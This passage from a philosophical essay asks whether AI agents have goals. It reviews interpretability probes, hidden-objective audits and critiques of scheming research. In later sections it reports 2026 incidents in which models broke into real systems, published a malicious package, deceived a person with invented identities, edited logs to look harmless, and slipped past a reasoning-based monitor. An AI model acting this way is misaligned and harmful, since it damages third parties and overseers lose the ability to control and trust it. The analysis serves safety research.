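The probe could get some of this accuracy from the grid's size alone, because 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid form the outer wall. Its accuracy on the agent and the goal is better evidence because their positions change from grid to grid. The probe tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the most likely square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids.

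After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

The same probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time before reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But random guessing is too weak a comparison, because people and programs crossing a room often walk in straight lines. If the model repeated its previous move 70 per cent of the time, a probe that always predicted five moves in one direction would be right about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴) without detecting any plan.

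### Does the model act on the map?

If the decoded map shows how the model represents the maze, it could explain some of the model's mistakes. A woman who takes a wrong turn because her map is out of date is still trying to get home. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the decoded map as well as on the true grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best on the decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

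Their own figures give a reason for doubt, because the moves fitted the true grid even better than the decoded map, at about 87 per cent. The figures imply that, out of every 100 moves, about 74 were best on both, 13 only on the true grid, 8 only on the decoded map and 5 on neither. If the model were using the decoded map to choose its moves, we would expect more moves to fit only the map than only the true grid. Also, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right. Comparing the decoded maps with randomly altered ones would show how much of the 57.9 per cent is due to chance.

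Arghal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their method, which reduces a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate squares, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. They may be right, but allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

Patching could have shown whether the model uses the map. The researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that different moves were best, and kept the pairs where the model chose a good move on both grids. Copying activations from one grid's run into the other's at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid symbols or immediately before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the same move was best on both grids,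 patching left the move unchanged, so it wasn't simply breaking the model.

The successful patches don't show much about the map. Replacing the activations in every layer at the grid symbols is close to giving the model the other grid, and replacing them in every layer just before the answer is close to giving it the other answer. The failures at single layers may mean that the information is spread across many layers, as Arghal and colleagues think. They may also mean that the model doesn't use the activations that the probe reads, since it can still draw on the grid in the prompt.

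A model would need to know where the goal square was even if it were told to avoid it, so a map of the grid isn't itself a goal, even if the model uses it. To look for the goal itself, researchers could keep the grid the same, tell the model to reach the square in some runs and avoid it in others, and see what changes inside the model.

### Networks that plan in a puzzle game

The evidence is much better for some smaller networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning without being given a planner or an explicit model of the game.

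The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better when they read the network's activations than when they read the board itself, so the probes weren't computing the answers on their own. Together the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the network had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if it had used the time to plan.

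Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' weights to the activations so that the long route became the plan. When they did this at the last layer, the network walked the long route and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent with random vectors of similar size. Edits to make it push a box the long way worked 80.6 per cent of the time, against 4.1 per cent with random vectors. At the first layer, the box edits worked 56.2 per cent of the time, against 31.5 per cent with random vectors.

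In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of a similar network without training a probe. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one activation for every square of the board, and 59 of them show paths. For example, a channel for "right" is strongly active on the squares where a box will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Editing the channels for boxes redirected the network 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than editing with probes.

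Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network makes its plans. Certain weights extend a path by one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another path can replace them. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. Anyone would probably have struggled to predict this without understanding a good deal about how the network works.

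These experiments show that a network can contain plans that guide its behavior. They don't isolate a goal, because Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the network still solved the level. A successful edit therefore changed the route, but the boxes still went to the targets. Perry looked for purpose in this combination of changing means and a constant end. If the network has a goal, it probably lies in how the weights process squares marked as targets, and no single activation seems to represent it.

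### Can a probe detect goals in general?

The Sokoban researchers knew what the network was supposed to do and looked for the parts that did it. A general goal detector would have to work on a network whose goals nobody knows. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to build one from a definition. They call a policy goal-directed if it looks like the solution to a problem in which only a few outcomes earn a reward. Their measure is

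G = P(policy | goal-directed source) / P(policy | less goal-directed source),

where a "source" is a way of generating policies, such as solving for a sparse reward or choosing actions at random. In practice they train a classifier to estimate which source a policy came from. If both sources are equally common and the classifier gives 75 per cent to the goal-directed one, G is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3.

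In small artificial decision problems, the best clue to a policy's goal-directedness score was how often it stayed where it was, with higher-scoring policies doing so less. This makes sense for an agent that has to reach distant rewards, but a night watchman whose job is to stay at his post would score badly.

Xu and Rivera compared two kinds of copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. One kind learned from every word-piece in a set of solved maths problems, and the other from only one random word-piece in each text. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when the copies had learned from a different set of maths problems. It also placed copies that learned from ten word-pieces between the two kinds.

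The classifier found something consistent, but there is little reason to call it goal-directedness. Learning from one word-piece instead of all of them only loosely resembles a sparse reward in a maze, and it doesn't obviously make a model more goal-directed. The classifier may only have detected how much each copy had learned from each text. Xu and Rivera describe the results as preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard used a different method to test whether goals can be read from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

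The experiment shows very little about agents, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't choose actions, respond to obstacles or pursue anything over time. The weights did contain the information that the classifier failed to extract. They determine everything such a network does, so anyone could run the network on points from both tasks and see which clouds it separates.

Raw weights are also hard to read because the order of units in a layer can be arbitrary. We can arrange ten interchangeable units in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does, but each order gives a different list of weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also discusses large weights that appear to have a role they don't, because they seem to connect parts of a network that are never active together on real data. Activations avoid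 this second problem because they show which parts are active on a given input. Xu and Rivera used activations, so the experiment doesn't test their method directly.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

A fairer test of goal detection is to give a language model an objective in secret and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. It also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits.

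Four teams who didn't know the objective searched the model for anything worrying. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams examined the model's activations, but they also questioned it and searched its training data, so their success doesn't show that they needed to examine its internals. In later tests on other models, an automated auditor did best with tools that worked from outside, although tools for reading internals sometimes helped.

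In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so they were easier to catch than Marks and colleagues meant their model to be.

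Auditors can get the answer wrong in these audits, as a realist about purpose would expect. But the answer counted as correct is the objective the researchers tried to train into the model. If the model had learned a different objective, an auditor who described it correctly would seem to be mistaken.

### Would a goal that we could edit settle the question?

If researchers found a goal inside the maze model, they could edit a few activations to make the model head for the key instead of the goal square. It would head for the key from any starting point and around unfamiliar walls, and it would still process mazes as well as before. Nobody has shown this for the maze model, but it would be like finding a thermostat's reference value and changing it from 20 to 18.

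If editing a goal inside a network changed its behaviour as predicted, that would be good evidence for realism, the view that purpose belongs to the system. The goal would be one of the causes of the behaviour, and an observer who misidentified it would make the wrong edit, and the model would go somewhere unexpected. This evidence would also answer part of Maturana and Varela's argument that purposes are not among the processes that produce a machine's states.

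Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that different mechanisms can serve the same goal is weaker than it first appears. One thermostat may store its reference value in the tension of a spring and another in a memory chip. An engineer who understands the spring won't know where to look in the chip, but she has no reason to conclude that the first thermostat lacks a reference value. The objection does make a universal goal detector unlikely. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four more Sokoban networks, but all of them had the same design and had learned the same game.

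The environment is a bigger problem for the view that a goal is an internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of an astronaut flying to the Evening Star, who is flying to Venus whether or not she knows it. They also cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found cells in mouse brains that track progress through a task rather than a particular destination. An animal may therefore reach a goal without anything inside it that represents that goal.

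A realist can accept both examples by treating a goal as a fact about a system together with its surroundings. But then an editable state inside the network would be only part of the goal. For example, an edit that made a mouse look for yellow things would send it to the cheese in one kitchen and the lemons in another.

The observer also chooses a probe's labels. Arghal and colleagues' probe could give only five answers, so it would have missed anything else the model was tracking. The answers aren't arbitrary, though. In the Sokoban experiments, edits based on trained probes worked much better than random ones, and different labels wouldn't have changed that. Researchers can still disagree about what to call something they have found.

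Suppose an engineer opens up the agent that always takes tea and finds a number stored for each drink, 0 for tea and 1 for coffee, and a mechanism that picks the drink with the lowest number. She could say that the agent likes coffee and always acts against its liking. She could also say that the numbers are penalties and that the agent prefers tea. She could learn exactly how the mechanism works by changing the numbers, but both descriptions would predict the same results. The second is more natural because a high number's only effect is to make the agent avoid that drink. If high numbers also made the agent recommend a drink to its friends, the first would be more plausible.

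Maturana died in 2021, so we can only infer his view of such experiments from his earlier work. He would probably have accepted every result but denied that the researchers had found a goal. On this view, when researchers replace some activations, that change in the network's structure leads to others, and the network produces a different word. Only someone who can see both the network and the maze connects those activations with a square on the grid, much as the pilot's friends connect his movements of the controls with a landing.

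This answer is consistent, but Maturana could no longer say that "goal" names nothing with a causal role inside the system. He would have to say that the state has all the effects a goal would have, and that calling it a goal is still the observer's contribution. A realist could reply that the same is true of calling a protein an enzyme. The experiments wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both would agree on what every edit does.

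### Chalmers's programme and the state of the field

Even if researchers agree to call some internal states goals, they still have to distinguish those states from beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. One central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. He considers whether this could be done with probes, with tools that split activations into simpler features, or with the reasoning that models write out. He also considers philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content.

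Arghal and colleagues present their study as a contribution to this programme, but much remains to be done. A log for the maze model might contain "the goal is in the top left corner" as a belief and "I am in the top left corner" as a desire. The probe provides a rough version of the belief. To show that the model has the desire, researchers would need to find a state that changes when the model's aim changes but not when only the maze changes.

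Chalmers's log also requires more than a list of concepts. Newer tools can name concepts active in the middle layers of a language model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a method that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. But finding "key" and "door" among the active concepts doesn't show whether the model wants the key, expects to find it or is just reading about it.

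Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. The translations aren't limited to labels researchers chose in advance, which partly answers the objection about labels. However, a language model can write plausible but false sentences about what it wants, so researchers still need to check the translations by changing the activations and observing the effects.

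Researchers disagree about how easy neural networks will be to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that individual neurons, which many people had considered too tangled to study, have roles that people can describe briefly and predict. If they are right, a network's parts may be easier to label than critics expect, but a goal could still depend on how thousands of those parts work together.

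Two leading research teams have meanwhile scaled back their efforts to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

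Part of the reason is that reading what models write is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. To explain why a model misbehaved, investigators often need to know what it was "thinking" at the time, and its written reasoning may no longer show this. Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

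## Incidents with AI agents and the charge of anthropomorphism

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and out of a rectangle. When they asked what had happened, all but one of the students described living creatures, usually people. A student might describe the big triangle as a bully and the other two shapes as a couple trying to get away from him.

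People who find a goal in an AI agent may be anthropomorphizing it, or attributing human traits to something that isn't human, as viewers do when they see goals in moving triangles. Language models invite this even more than triangles do, because they learn from text in which people write about what they want. A model that writes that it mustn't get caught may only be continuing a story the way such stories usually go. The researchers who report scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, were mostly looking for it, and they often wrote the stories they gave the models. We would therefore expect some reports of scheming even if no model had any goals.

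The film also suggests how to answer this objection. The big triangle would have followed the same path whatever the students did, even if one of them had held a ruler across the screen. So something can look purposeful without having a purpose. To find out whether an AI agent differs from the triangle, we have to put an obstacle in its way and see whether it finds a way around.

### Lessons from the talking apes

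*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the most careful version of the objection. It compares research on scheming by AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers noted such feats but didn't work out how often they would happen by chance.

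A chimpanzee who knows 132 signs can make 17,424 two-sign sequences (132 × 132). If ten of these would impress a trainer in any given situation, and she makes 200 a day at random, she will impress him about once every nine days.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for him in the jungle. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs long, but it just repeated a request for an orange. When Terrace recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. People had made the same mistake with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's breathing.

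Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, but they seldom mention that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the experimenters had told or trained the models to underperform, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. Other experimenters told a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

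They ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions, and decide in advance what would count as scheming. They also want less mentalistic wording. They say a model deceives someone only if it gives false information while keeping an accurate account of the facts to itself. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow. They themselves write that a model "believed" it would be retrained when they praise one study for its control condition.

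Some safety researchers will reply that we shouldn't wait for evidence of this quality, because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence. They are right that the severity of a danger doesn't make it more likely. But the worse a danger is, the less likely it has to be before we act, which is why a one per cent chance of failure is tolerable in a lift's lights but not in its brakes.

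The comparison with apes also supports less scepticism than it seems to. Terrace argued that Nim signed because he had learned that it brought him food and tickles. On this account, Nim did not use grammar, but he still had a goal. Similarly, if a model that seems to scheme is really following instructions, its goal is ordinary rather than sinister. Showing that the model has no goal at all would take a further argument.

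### Wiener's bottle factory

Another reply is that a machine can do harm whatever we say about its mind. The argument goes back at least to 1960, when Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. If it makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, it will have 720,000 unsold bottles after 180 days, and its owner may go bankrupt. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that counts as a win under those rules but destroys the country.

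Wiener added that people control machines by feedback too. A patient with healthy muscles can't stand up if he gets no information about the position of his legs. Likewise, a working off switch doesn't help an operator if the machine is so fast that she learns too late that she should have pressed it.

None of this depends on whether the purpose is the machine's own. The homing torpedo of the 1943 paper can sink a ship even if it has no inner life. But danger alone is no reason to talk about goals, since a drifting mine can sink the same ship and we can describe it without them. The captain needs to know which one she is facing because they respond differently to what she does. If she changes course, she may avoid the mine, but the torpedo will turn to follow her. A noisemaker may draw the torpedo away, but it won't affect the mine. Wiener's argument therefore supports talk of goals when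 we need it to predict how something will respond to our precautions.

### The intrusions of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a made-up company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

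The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
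- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it went on to enter other people's systems.

Meta and Google have reported similar events, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the cases known by then as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they mostly treated the internet as part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task.

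Summerfield and colleagues had warned against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. They were right in this case, but following their warning led to a harsher verdict on the models. Explaining the models' behavior as an honest mistake was more innocent, but it also meant attributing beliefs to them, on weaker evidence.

### Putting something in the agent's way

To test what was driving Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers went back to certain moments in the record, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. At a point just before the model committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the outside system was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model still acted outside the test in about 45 per cent of continuations, about the same share as without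 the added signs.

This is the kind of controlled experiment that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and it could have supported the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. If the model had continued only because it thought everything was simulated, evidence that the system was real should have made it stop more often. Its judgement also seems to have depended on what it was doing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each of the system's responses in isolation, they judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

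A simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue whatever they have been doing. The researchers found some evidence for this when they reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and a system could show it without having a goal.

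But momentum doesn't explain how the models changed course. When an edited record included an explicit statement that the outside system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package there. In 22 per cent of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. The research model likewise left its targets alone every time after seeing unmistakable evidence that they were real, and went looking for simulated ones. Both models changed their means but kept the same end, which was Perry's sign of purpose and is something the triangles in the film never do.

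In another experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could leave the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. Once its original target had shut down, the model left within four turns every time. A model whose goal was to break into as many systems as possible, or to find the hidden information by any means, would have had no reason to leave. Its goal seems to have been closer to completing the task in a way its instructions allowed.

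These experiments have weaknesses. Other Claude models simulated some of the outside systems' responses and classified most of the results. The researchers also translated some of Mythos 5's activations into text, and the text suggested that the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers this evidence weak. *Position* (2026), which builds on Summerfield and colleagues in critiquing misalignment research, adds that researchers who study models' internals can reach different findings by choosing different methods.

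### A misconfigured test or a reckless agent?

We can therefore describe the incidents as the result of a badly configured test or of agents that discounted evidence and continued. Both descriptions are partly right, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. The descriptions differ more in what they lead us to expect next.

If configuration fully explains the incidents, they should happen only when the set-up contains a mistake, and any capable model told to break into something should behave in much the same way. If recklessness also matters, some models should behave more recklessly than others in the same set-up, and incidents should also happen in tests where nobody accidentally gave the model internet access.

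AISI's *Incident Report* compares seven models on a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent). There were none in the 44 runs with other models.

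These figures favour the recklessness account, though less strongly than they would if the runs had been independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. But AISI reports that in other runs agents went beyond their limits even with the instructions they needed.

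Anthropic's own simulations support the same conclusion. In ordinary software and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates don't establish a fixed ranking of the models, because when Opus 5 took over partway through the research model's record, it held back less often than the research model had.

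The two accounts also suggest different repairs. Someone who blames the configuration will seal the test environment, check its connections and monitor it, while someone who blames recklessness will train models on impossible tasks and reward them for stopping. In Anthropic's experiments, a version of Mythos 5 with more training of this general kind showed less biased reasoning. Doing both makes sense, since the seal may fail and training doesn't always work.

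Giving an agent a working way to give up is a fix we might overlook if we thought only about locks. It changes the environment, but whether it helps depends on what the agent is trying to do. It wouldn't stop a burglar, but it might well have stopped the early version of Opus 4.6, which had tried to leave.

Summerfield and colleagues argued that a fully compliant model is less worrying than one that schemes, because you can tell it what to do. The models in these incidents were only partly compliant. They pursued the task they had been given, but Mythos 5 often disregarded a reminder of its limits after three more turns. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, thinks that none of the year's incidents involved an AI going rogue, and that this is why they should worry us. Wiener would probably have agreed, since the bottle factory in his example also does what its owner asked.

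### Who is to blame?

Many critics object to the word "rogue" because of how it assigns responsibility. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it lets companies escape blame. Miers (2026) suspects that companies prefer it to the embarrassing truth that engineers had misconfigured their own tests. She compares the agents to a robot dog that nudges an open door and walks in. The choice of grammatical subject also affects who seems responsible. AISI wrote that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action, while the programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that AISI had accidentally attacked other companies (Willison 2026).

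The critics are right about the word "rogue", which suggests that an agent has abandoned its task for a purpose of its own. Anthropic found no sign of this in its four cases. Miers's comparison fits Mythos 5 less well, because it kept trying after many failures. It also fits OpenAI's models less well, because they escaped their test through a previously unknown flaw rather than an open door.

Describing an agent's goal also doesn't excuse the people who built it. If a farmer's dog kills a neighbour's sheep, the farmer can't defend himself by saying that the dog was trying to catch the sheep. If he knew that it chased sheep and left the gate open anyway, he is more to blame.

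Anthropic was responsible for more under the recklessness account than under the configuration account. A faulty connection is the fault of whoever set up the test, which included an outside contractor. When investigators considered recklessness, they also looked at how Anthropic had trained the model. The company had made two versions of Mythos 5 and had trained one to accept that some tasks were impossible. It chose the other, largely because employees found it more usable, and now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake.

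### The cost of getting the goal wrong

A wrong ascription can make people less safe. In a test on the Mythos 5 record, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the users' messages, it flagged about 50 per cent. There was much the same mistake in the July report, which had relied on the model's account of itself.

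Investigators who wrongly assumed that the models wanted to escape might spend months looking for secret plans and overlook the broken command for giving up. Refusing to consider goals at all could be just as harmful, because engineers might block one route and be surprised when the agent tried another.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against attributing mental states to AI systems based on their performance without adequate evidence. That is sensible, but it applies to reassuring attributions, such as "it thought it was in a simulation", as much as to alarming ones, such as "it wanted to escape".

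"Deception" is a difficult case. AISI used the phrase "goal-directed deception" for an agent that invented identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code. A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues at the same institute had urged caution with such words. The agent later edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which suggests that it kept track of what was true. But AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the person was a character in the exercise, it may have been deceiving him only as a poker player deceives an opponent. He needed protection either way, and a human reviewer rejected the code.

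### Useful for safety, but intrinsic?

If the recklessness account keeps making better predictions, engineers will have a good reason to talk about what their agents are trying to do, and anyone who refuses to will be worse at preventing accidents. But that wouldn't show that the agents have intrinsic purposes. An enactivist could use the account every day and still maintain that Mythos 5 had nothing at stake. Even a realist about purpose could say that the goal wasn't the model's own, because the task came from a prompt and the persistence probably came from training.

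The investigation didn't settle what the models believed either. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, though they could still agree on which edits made the model stop.

A sailor can find her way home by treating the sky as a sphere that turns around the earth. There is no such sphere, so a description can be useful, even for saving lives, without everything in it being true. But the method works because the stars really do change position relative to her ship as it predicts.
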